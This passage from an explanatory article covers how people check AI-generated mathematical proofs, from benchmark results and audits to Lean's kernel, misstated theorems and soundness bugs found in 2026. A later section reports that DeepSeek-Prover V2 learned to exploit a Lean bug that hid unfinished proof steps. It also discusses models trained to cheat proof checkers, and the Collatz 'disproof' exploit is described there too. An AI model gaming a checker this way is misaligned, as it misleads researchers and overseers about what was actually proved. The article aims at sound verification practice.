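The best systems have clearly improved, although ten problems are too few to measure the change precisely. First Proof credits ProofCouncil with a gain of two since June, apparently counting a problem that it could not answer because of errors on OpenAI's servers. The choice of problems also affects the rates. Before the June test, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, and none solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark, so the set is harder than a random sample. But every problem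 also had a known proof of at most eight pages (12 in October), which makes the set easier than much research.

Readers still have a good deal to check. Three of the ten proofs taken directly from GPT-6 Astra failed, and only four of the ten had adequate citations. Siege could decline to submit an answer, but the answers it did submit still needed checking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to submit answers to five problems, and that only three of its other five answers counted as correct.

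Success is much rarer on problems that nobody has selected for having a short solution. In the early-2026 study of Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, an AI system screened the candidate answers before human experts evaluated them, according to *From Solvers to Research*. The researchers counted 13 problems as addressed (less than 2%), and five solutions seemed new (less than 1%). These figures measure how often the whole process succeeded. They don't give the error rate of Gemini's proofs, because a problem can fail either for lack of a plausible answer or because an expert found a mistake.

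By October, OpenAI was claiming results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or roughly 9%. It had already withdrawn three proofs, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This rate is not directly comparable with the Gemini rate, because the problems differ and experts had evaluated the 13 Gemini results.

### When the checker makes the mistake

In August 2026 auditors reported a serious error in one of the proofs in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A key condition seemed to refer to the opposite of the event the argument needed. The auditors later withdrew the claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* what went wrong.

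The proof is about players who share quantum entanglement and play n copies of a game at once. Let D be a set of these games and |D| the number of games in it. The condition in OpenAI's manuscript is

(1 / (n − |D|)) × Σ P(lose game i | win every game in D) > δ

where the sum runs over the games outside D. In words, if the players have won every game in D, their average chance of losing each remaining game is more than δ. At least one of the remaining games must then have a chance of loss above δ. Adding that game to D multiplies the probability of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. As long as the condition continues to hold, the argument can repeat this step. With δ = 0.1, twenty repetitions bring the probability below 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

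In OpenAI's manuscript, "win game i" is W with a subscript i, and "lose game i" is the same symbol with a bar on top. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors saw a condition about winning instead of losing. That condition would not support the step, because players who win every game satisfy it and their probability of winning everything never falls. The auditors' objection was reasonable for the formula they had read.

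Anyone could have caught this by comparing the extracted text with the typeset page, even without knowing quantum theory. A specialist also had reason to suspect it, because a proof that the chance of winning shrinks has to use the chance of losing somewhere. The same risk arises whenever a person or an AI reviewer works from extracted text, especially when an objection depends on a single sign or symbol.

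Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments covering all ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and found no confirmed error in a main result. They took part in the reviewing and used AI to help write the article, so their summary is not independent. They do not claim that the reviewers verified everything. They distinguish a confirmed error from a gap in the proof, an omitted derivation that a reader can recover, and "verification incomplete", meaning that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge.

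They put Chapter 8, on a bound for the volume of certain convex shapes, in the last category. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several analytic passages were too compressed to check independently. Neither found a false step. Chapter 7 is better supported, because a later paper claims a stronger version of its theorem. If that paper is correct and uses the same definitions, a reader can accept Chapter 7's conclusion without working through OpenAI's proof.

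## What does a machine-checked proof leave for a person to check?

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied the proof for four years and reported being 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales started a project to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work.

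Agents have made this kind of work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read those lines, but someone still has to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions the proof relies on.

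### How Lean accepts a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n looks like this:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the vertical bar means "divides". The proof goes after `:=`, where the word `sorry` is a placeholder for it.

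In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what the author wrote, including shortcuts such as "simplify this expression", into a much plainer language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation against the rules of logic. A bug in the elaborator should do no harm, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results.

To the kernel, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The simplest example is a proof that P implies P:

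```
example (P : Prop) : P → P := fun h => h
```

Here `h` stands for a proof of P, and the function returns it unchanged. The kernel confirms that the function takes a proof of P and returns a proof of P. A long proof contains many more of these functions, nested inside one another, but the kernel checks them the same way.

If the kernel works correctly (kernels have had bugs), a statement it accepts follows from the axioms, however ugly the proof. The First Proof referees often found that a fluent written proof had skipped its hardest step. In Lean, an agent can skip a step only by filling the gap with `sorry` or an extra axiom, both of which are detectable.

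Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of anything, with a warning, so that people can work on one part of a long proof at a time. The command `#print axioms` lists whatever a theorem assumes without proof. As the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain, the command can detect `sorry` because Lean stores it as part of the proof. It will therefore find a gap in a minor lemma thousands of lines away from the main theorem. In a finished proof, the list should normally contain only Lean's three standard axioms:

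- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups related objects together, the related objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to choose an element from anything that is not empty.

An agent that cannot prove a difficult lemma could declare it as an axiom, and the kernel would accept everything that follows from it. This can be legitimate when the lemma is a published theorem that would take too long to formalise. But Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion among Lean users, argues that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

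Skipping this check has already caused trouble. In April 2025 a Lean user noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. A bug in an old version of Lean had closed some steps with `sorry` without warning. Niels Voss, who recounts the case in the discussion that Rute started, notes that `#print axioms` would have caught it.

The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes checks that require no knowledge of the mathematics, such as whether the code compiles and whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. If the build omits that file, everything else can compile without Lean ever checking the theorem.

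Checking a large proof also takes a large computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

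### How a proved theorem can say the wrong thing

The official reference manual for Lean tells users to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean will reject a statement that makes no sense, such as one that adds a number to a set, but it has no way to tell whether a meaningful statement is the one the author intended. The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

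```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers.

A mistake like this usually gets noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous if the agent's task is to prove *or disprove* a conjecture, since the agent can then "disprove" the misstated version in one line. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are worse still, because the agent finds a proof and Lean accepts it.

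One way to make a theorem too easy is to include a condition that nothing satisfies:

```
theorem below_zero (P : ℕ → Prop) : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 0 → P n
```

This means that every natural number below 0 has property P. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true for any P, including "is both even and odd". The problem is easy to see with `n < 0`, but a research theorem can have a dozen technical conditions, and it may take a specialist to see that two of them contradict each other. A good test is to ask for an example that meets all the conditions and have Lean check it. Someone who knows the field can usually name an object that the theorem should cover.

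Subtraction is another trap. There are no negative natural numbers, so when Lean subtracts one natural number from another it stops at zero, and 2 − 8 is 0. The formula (n − 1) + 1 = n then fails at n = 0, where the left side equals 1. The same rule also makes some false claims provable:

```
theorem seven_divides (n : ℕ) : 7 ∣ n - n^3
```

In ordinary arithmetic, n = 2 gives −6, which is not a multiple of 7. In Lean, n − n³ is 0 for every natural number n, so 7 always divides it. The earlier theorem about n³ − n is unaffected because n³ is never smaller than n. An author can avoid the problem by stating the theorem for integers, where subtraction works as usual.

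Lean also requires every function to return a value for every input. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, therefore supplies a default value where mathematicians would call an expression undefined. For example, it sets both 1/0 and the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of an empty set of natural numbers to 0. These defaults do not lead to contradictions, because the library's theorems include conditions such as "x is not 0" where they need them, but they can change what a statement means.

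Suppose a researcher wants a proof that an algorithm succeeds within ten steps. The agent considers all the values of k for which the algorithm has succeeded after k steps, and states that the smallest is at most 10:

```
sInf {k : ℕ | succeeds k} ≤ 10
```

If the algorithm never succeeds, the set is empty, its infimum is 0, and the statement is true. The agent should also have to prove that the set is not empty. Similarly, a theorem that a trial's dropout rate is at most 5% would hold for a group with no patients, because Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0.

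Mathematicians can learn to read Lean statements fairly quickly. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalised his papers correctly, although he was probably the worst student on the course. This was his own assessment, and nobody tested whether he would notice a planted error. He also knew exactly what his theorems should say, so his experience shows how little Lean a specialist needs but doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same job.

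### Lean does not check the written proof

Readers often meet a formal proof as a supplement to an ordinary paper. Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper, though readers may assume they are the same. In an experiment by Bastounis and colleagues, a chatbot given a proof with a wrongly factorised cubic replaced the wrong proof with a correct one without saying so.

The chatbot also replaced a proof that was already correct. The theorem says that if A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, then the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof first changed coordinates to make every entry off the diagonal zero. The chatbot's Lean proof instead used the symmetry of A to show that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of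 A, which cannot be negative. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the sum is 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Both proofs work, but Lean never checked the change of coordinates in the written proof.

The mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work has a similar cause. The lemma is about the equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ in terms of the derivatives of F.

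Both proofs break F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, with a larger |k| for a shorter wave. Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by at most about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can cost one more factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The terms that the proof has to add up are therefore no larger than about

|k|ᵐ × |k| × 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³

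The number of pairs at distance about r from the origin is roughly proportional to r, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. The Lean proof assumes one more derivative of F, which makes its lemma weaker. It gets terms of size 1/|k|⁴, whose total is also finite.

Bastounis and colleagues still accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct. The functions in this lemma are smooth, meaning that they have derivatives of every order, so the fifth extra derivative is always available, and the formal proof reached the theorem from its own weaker lemma. But a mathematician who wants to cite the paper's sharper bound cannot rely on Lean for it and has to read the written proof.

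They also found a larger mismatch in the part of the paper showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using a quantity B, which measures how much the two solutions differ within a region. The Lean bound also involves a quantity A, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper shows that B cannot be large unless A is, but it does not limit A in terms of B, so its bound does not follow from the Lean one. The written proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators.

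OpenAI described its code as formalising the results in its papers. If "results" means only the main theorems, the two mismatches do not contradict this description, but a reader should not assume that Lean has also checked the lemmas as printed. Bastounis and colleagues describe manually comparing the papers with the code as delicate and very time-consuming, even with GPT-6 Astra helping to look for mismatches. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this work, because someone would have to check the translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in such translations.

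### The Riemann Hypothesis: a huge proof of a short statement

Sometimes there is no written proof to compare. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read.

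The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The Lean statement is equivalent to this slightly simpler version:

```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

It says that if s is a complex number where zeta is zero, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Even this short statement requires some knowledge of Lean's conventions:

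- The formula has `n + 1` because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The first excluded zero is therefore −2.
- The zeta function has no value at s = 1. Lean has to give it one, and the condition `s ≠ 1` keeps that arbitrary value out of the theorem.
- For natural numbers, Lean rounds division down, so 1/2 would be 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, so Lean reads 1/2 as a half.

A reader must also know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. One way to check a definition is to look at what people have proved from it. Mathlib contains a proof that `riemannZeta` equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these two properties determine the function's value at every complex number except 1.

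This statement was also written by other people, long before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll reported it in a July 2025 journal paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, together with a proof of a classical theorem about primes. So neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the wording to suit the argument.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. The audit answered four questions that Buzzard published nine days earlier.

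| Question | What the auditors examined | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files | Dozens of people, who obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | A separate file with the statement alone, compared with the theorem in Alpöge's library | Two independent programs, Comparator and con-leche |
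| Is the proof valid? | The exported proof | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

Only the first question required people to judge what the mathematics means. The third needs checking because a library of 17 million lines could redefine a word or symbol somewhere else, changing the meaning of the line `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis` in the main file. The auditors therefore wrote a "challenge file" that imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` in place of each proof. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's public index of packages, Comparator guarantees that a theorem has the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. This holds as long as the kernel and the software that isolates the untrusted code both work.

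*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the technical details of an audit done at MIT. The theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. All 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Older versions of two other checkers could not process it because they did not support one of its definitions, but a newer version of one of them accepted it.

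Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent built on the same family of models that produced the proof. The page includes the logs, the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks, so readers don't have to take the agent's word for the results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The checkers worked from an exported list of proof steps, so malicious code in the library could not interfere with them.

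It is reasonable to accept a machine-checked theorem even if nobody has read the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel, the program that checks the proof, in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

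The joint certificate of the Lean and Mathlib communities covers less than some reports of the result imply. Alpöge also claimed the *generalised* Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians use for statements of different breadth. Sutherland specifies that the Lean theorem covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The two comparison programs can confirm that this theorem matches its challenge file, but the certificate covers only the statement of the original hypothesis.

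Lean did not check Alpöge's explanation of the argument either. He says the proof adapts a method from 1969, and that Claude worked out crucial parts in which he is not yet an expert. He took his account of those parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". As with the Navier–Stokes paper, the explanation could be wrong even though the theorem is right.

By December 2026 no one fully understood the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Techno-Science reports that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

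### When the statement is long or obscure

The formal statements of most theorems are harder to check than that of the Riemann Hypothesis. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguishes famous conjectures, whose formal statements many people have examined, from the ordinary lemmas and theorems in a new paper. For an ordinary result, the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the written one, even with an honest and cooperative author.

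In OpenAI's release of October 2026, 290 results came with Lean code, according to the Xena post. For about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One result is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could think that a machine had confirmed the conjecture.

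Even when the theorem is the right one, its statement may take weeks to read. Mathlib does not yet define everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. A recent attempt required more than 10,000 lines of new Lean code just to state it.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, raises the same difficulty. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, including those of all the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. These lines are in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

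Buzzard considers a proof to be by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right. If the library defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But a proof only rules out errors that would make the theorem false. If a definition wrongly allowed extra groups onto the list, every finite simple group would still be on it. An expert would have to notice the extra groups, or ask for a separate proof that everything on the list belongs there.

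An error in a definition also spreads to later theorems that use it. Some enthusiasts now want AI to formalise all known mathematics as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

A person needs to check the formal statements especially carefully when an agent attempts many problems and reports only the ones it solved. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, gave agents 353 open Erdős problems written in Lean. The best agent resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

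With only nine of the 353 Erdős problems solved, even rare misstatements matter. If translation into formal language had accidentally made 2% of the problems easy, an agent would be much more likely to solve those than the hard ones, and these roughly seven problems could make up most of its successes. The 2% is only an illustration, but it suggests that a specialist should first compare each of the nine solved problems carefully with the question Erdős asked, and leave the 344 unsolved ones for later.

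## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Accepting a machine-checked theorem without reading its proof relies on the kernel working correctly. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and so did a second checker. The disproof exploited a bug. People found a series of similar bugs in the months before and after, most of them with the help of AI.

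### Soundness

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms. A soundness bug is a fault that makes it accept something else. The worst kind allows a proof of `False`, which is Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, because anyone who has a proof of `False` can prove everything:

```
example (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Here `h` stands for a proof of `False`, and the line turns it into a proof of any statement P. The same thing happens in ordinary reasoning. Suppose someone has proved both that a number is even and that it is not. The first result implies that "the number is even, or the Riemann Hypothesis is true". The second result rules out the first option, so the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The same steps, with "false" in place of "true", prove that the Riemann Hypothesis is false.

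A lot of mathematics can depend on one small program. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Contributors entered their work in Lean, which checked it automatically, because there was too much for human moderators to review.

The kernel might be wrong because the logic it implements is faulty or because the program implements that logic incorrectly. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains how much a reader has to assume about the logic. For some theorems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, it is enough that the logic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, four specific numbers would break it, and the logic could prove this by arithmetic. A consistent logic could not then also prove the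 theorem.

Trusting a proof about the Collatz conjecture requires assuming more than that the logic is free of contradictions. The conjecture says that a certain process stops for every starting number, and if it fails for some number, a finite calculation might not reveal this. So a logic without contradictions could still prove something false about the conjecture. But the bugs of 2026 were faults in programs, and nobody has reported a flaw in Lean's logic itself.

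### Three layers of software

Everyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust a kernel. Many readers also trust the program around it without realising. That program includes the elaborator, the commands that search for proof steps, and the code that records which theorems the kernel has accepted. Authors can extend it with "metaprograms", which run while Lean reads a file. A metaprogram can change what the source code means and can read and write files on the user's computer.

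Some proofs depend on compiled code too. The kernel normally carries out a calculation step by step, which can be very slow. An author can instead have Lean compile the calculation into a fast program, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. The proof then also relies on the compiler, and on the compiled version of every function giving the same answer as its logical definition.

### The Collatz "disproof"

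The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that this is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. A week-old version of Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust, also accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day.

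The bug was in the way the kernel checks new types of object. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members, and the definition can refer to other types, as when a tree is defined as a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel translates it into a simpler one. The translation could drop parts of the original, and the kernel never examined those parts. The Collatz proof contained an invalid expression in one of them.

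The elaborator would have rejected the expression, but the proof used a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel. This is the reverse of the usual arrangement, in which the kernel catches the elaborator's mistakes.

Nanoda did examine the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one component from a larger object, Nanoda did not check that the object was of the right type. The invalid expression in the Collatz proof happened to extract a component from an object of the wrong type. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it by the time the Lean bug became known, but anyone using an older version was still exposed.

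Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that several people found such bugs at about the same time because models had recently become good enough to find them.

The bug is real, but Kumar also had a reason to publicise it. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used the disproof when he launched his company, which relies on Candle, a rival checker that he helped to write and whose own code has been proved correct.

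### Other bugs found in 2026

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), exploiting it required running a malicious metaprogram alongside the kernel. An attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that compares a theorem with a trusted copy of its statement.

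The developers then examined the kernel more widely. Version 4.33, which Lean (2026) released on 10 August, fixes five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of these, including Kumar's, could also let a false proof past Comparator if Comparator used only Lean's own kernel.

OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he found using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two different working exploits. Lean (2026) released fixes for all three on 21 August and urged everyone on version 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade. The same release replaced old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in the library could also lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases.

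*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault in Lean's compiled code that the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. One of Lean's functions cuts a piece out of a text. In an extreme case, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the blue marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

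The bug was outside the kernel, which was set to accept the compiled answer as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` listed that axiom alongside the three standard ones, which would have warned any reader who ran it. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the bug about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

| Fault | Found by | What catches the false proof |
|---|---|---|
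| Kernel allowed stray variables in some definitions | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| Kernel skipped part of some type definitions (Collatz) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Current version of Nanoda |
| Kernel's judgement of whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda |
| Kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably Lean4Lean; Nanoda accepted the proof |
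| A counter in Lean's memory management overflowed | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Kernels that don't run on Lean's own software |
| Compiled function disagreed with its definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Axiom listing |

Other proof assistants have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven kernel bugs in Rocq in 2026. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, another long-established proof assistant, and in many others.

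### Will agents exploit these bugs?

Developers train models to write proofs by rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof. The pessimistic argument is that a model that stumbles on a way to get false proofs accepted will therefore learn to use it, even if nobody asks it to cheat.

DeepSeek-Prover V2 learned to use a bug outside the kernel, in an old version of Lean, that hid unfinished steps in proofs. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the model's smaller version still relied on the bug when attempting 659 competition problems. They kept only proofs that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`, then listed the axioms each one used.

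| Attempts per problem | Invalid proofs from simple sampling | Invalid proofs from guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

More attempts produced more invalid proofs. The guided search, which used Lean's acceptance to choose where to look next, also produced more of them than simple sampling did, although Vamshi and Yang do not claim that the search caused the difference. The axiom listing exposed all of these invalid proofs. A kernel bug would be more serious, because the listing might show no unusual axiom for a false proof that relied on the bug.

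The optimistic argument is that the same models help find bugs before anyone exploits them. Someone reported every fault in the first table, and the developers fixed each within days or weeks. They also added checks that should block exploits nobody has thought of yet.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it but take 48 hours or more to discover the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement would count.

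Max works in security and the mathematical verification of software. He expects training to lead models to cheat proof checkers because it has led them to cheat elsewhere, and he notes that OpenAI has not made clear whether its models found the bugs when asked to or while trying to cheat in training. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks a false proof will be hard to hide from people who can inspect it in many ways. For example, writing out the invalid definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

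Thomas's argument is convincing for results that attract attention. Everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof could see that it cheated, but claims to have settled a famous problem attract reviewers. An agent's proof of a minor lemma may never get two experienced readers, so false lemmas could go unnoticed even if Thomas won his bet. Thomas himself worries most about a small exploit inside a very large proof, and agents now write proofs of more than 10 million lines.

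### How independent are two checkers?

A second kernel protects very well against accidents. If an honest but mistaken proof has a one in a million chance of triggering a bug in each kernel, and the bugs are unrelated, the chance that both kernels accept it is one in a trillion.

This calculation fails when a person or a training process is searching for an invalid proof that both kernels will accept. The search only has to succeed once, so the risk depends on whether both kernels contain a usable bug. If each independently has a 30% chance of containing one, there is a 9% chance that both do. These numbers are invented, but the Collatz proof shows that a single expression can exploit a different bug in each of two kernels.

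Kernels can also share a bug. Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too because its code for handling new types was adapted from Lean's own kernel, although *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents it as an independent reimplementation. Even separately written programs can fail in the same place. According to the paper, soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, and a second developer may easily overlook the same case. Nanoda accepted one of the three false proofs from OpenAI, and this time a single fault was enough to make both programs accept the proof.

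Thomas adds that Lean's logic still has no complete mathematical specification and is partly defined by what the kernel accepts. Someone writing a new kernel therefore has good reason to copy the official one in doubtful cases.

Checking a proof with more kernels still helps. Lean's developers now run the Collatz exploit against 19 programs and list the results in Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Fifteen programs reject it, two accept it, and two return no verdict. The two that accept it are an old version of Lean's kernel and a program that only reads the file without checking it. These results do not show how many programs would have rejected the proof in July, because their developers have had time to fix them. Some of the programs, such as "sokonanoda" and "still-nanoda", appear from their names to be related to Nanoda, so the 15 rejections are probably not all independent.

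### What a careful user runs

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The blue marks in the editor are enough for everyday work with honest colleagues, but a proof from an agent needs more:

1. **Current versions of every checker.** Nanoda's protection against the Collatz proof depended on an update that was about a week old.
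2. **A list of the axioms.** It should contain only the three standard ones. An axiom from compiled code means that outside checkers cannot confirm the proof, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.
3. **A comparison with a trusted copy of the statement.** Someone who knows what the theorem should say has to write the copy. Comparator then builds the agent's proof in an isolated environment, which keeps its metaprograms away from the check.
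4. **A second kernel.** Comparator can run Nanoda as well as Lean's kernel, but the sample configuration on Reservoir has this option switched off, so the user has to turn it on.

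## What must a researcher know to check a schema?

A program that checks data against a schema can have bugs, as a proof checker can. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests tools that force a model's output to fit a schema, and distinguishes those that reject valid data from those that let invalid data through. Even a perfect checker only confirms that the data have the shape the schema describes. A table can pass every check even if patients are mixed up or failed experiments are left out.

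### What a schema fixes

A schema makes at least six decisions, and the person who asked for it may not have thought about all of them. In the blood-pressure study, each decision leaves room for a mistake that the database would accept:

| Decision | In the study | A mistake the database would accept |
|---|---|---|
| What one row stands for | One reading | A clinic enters the average of three readings |
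| Which fields identify a row (the key) | Patient number and date | A second clinic uses the same patient numbers for other people |
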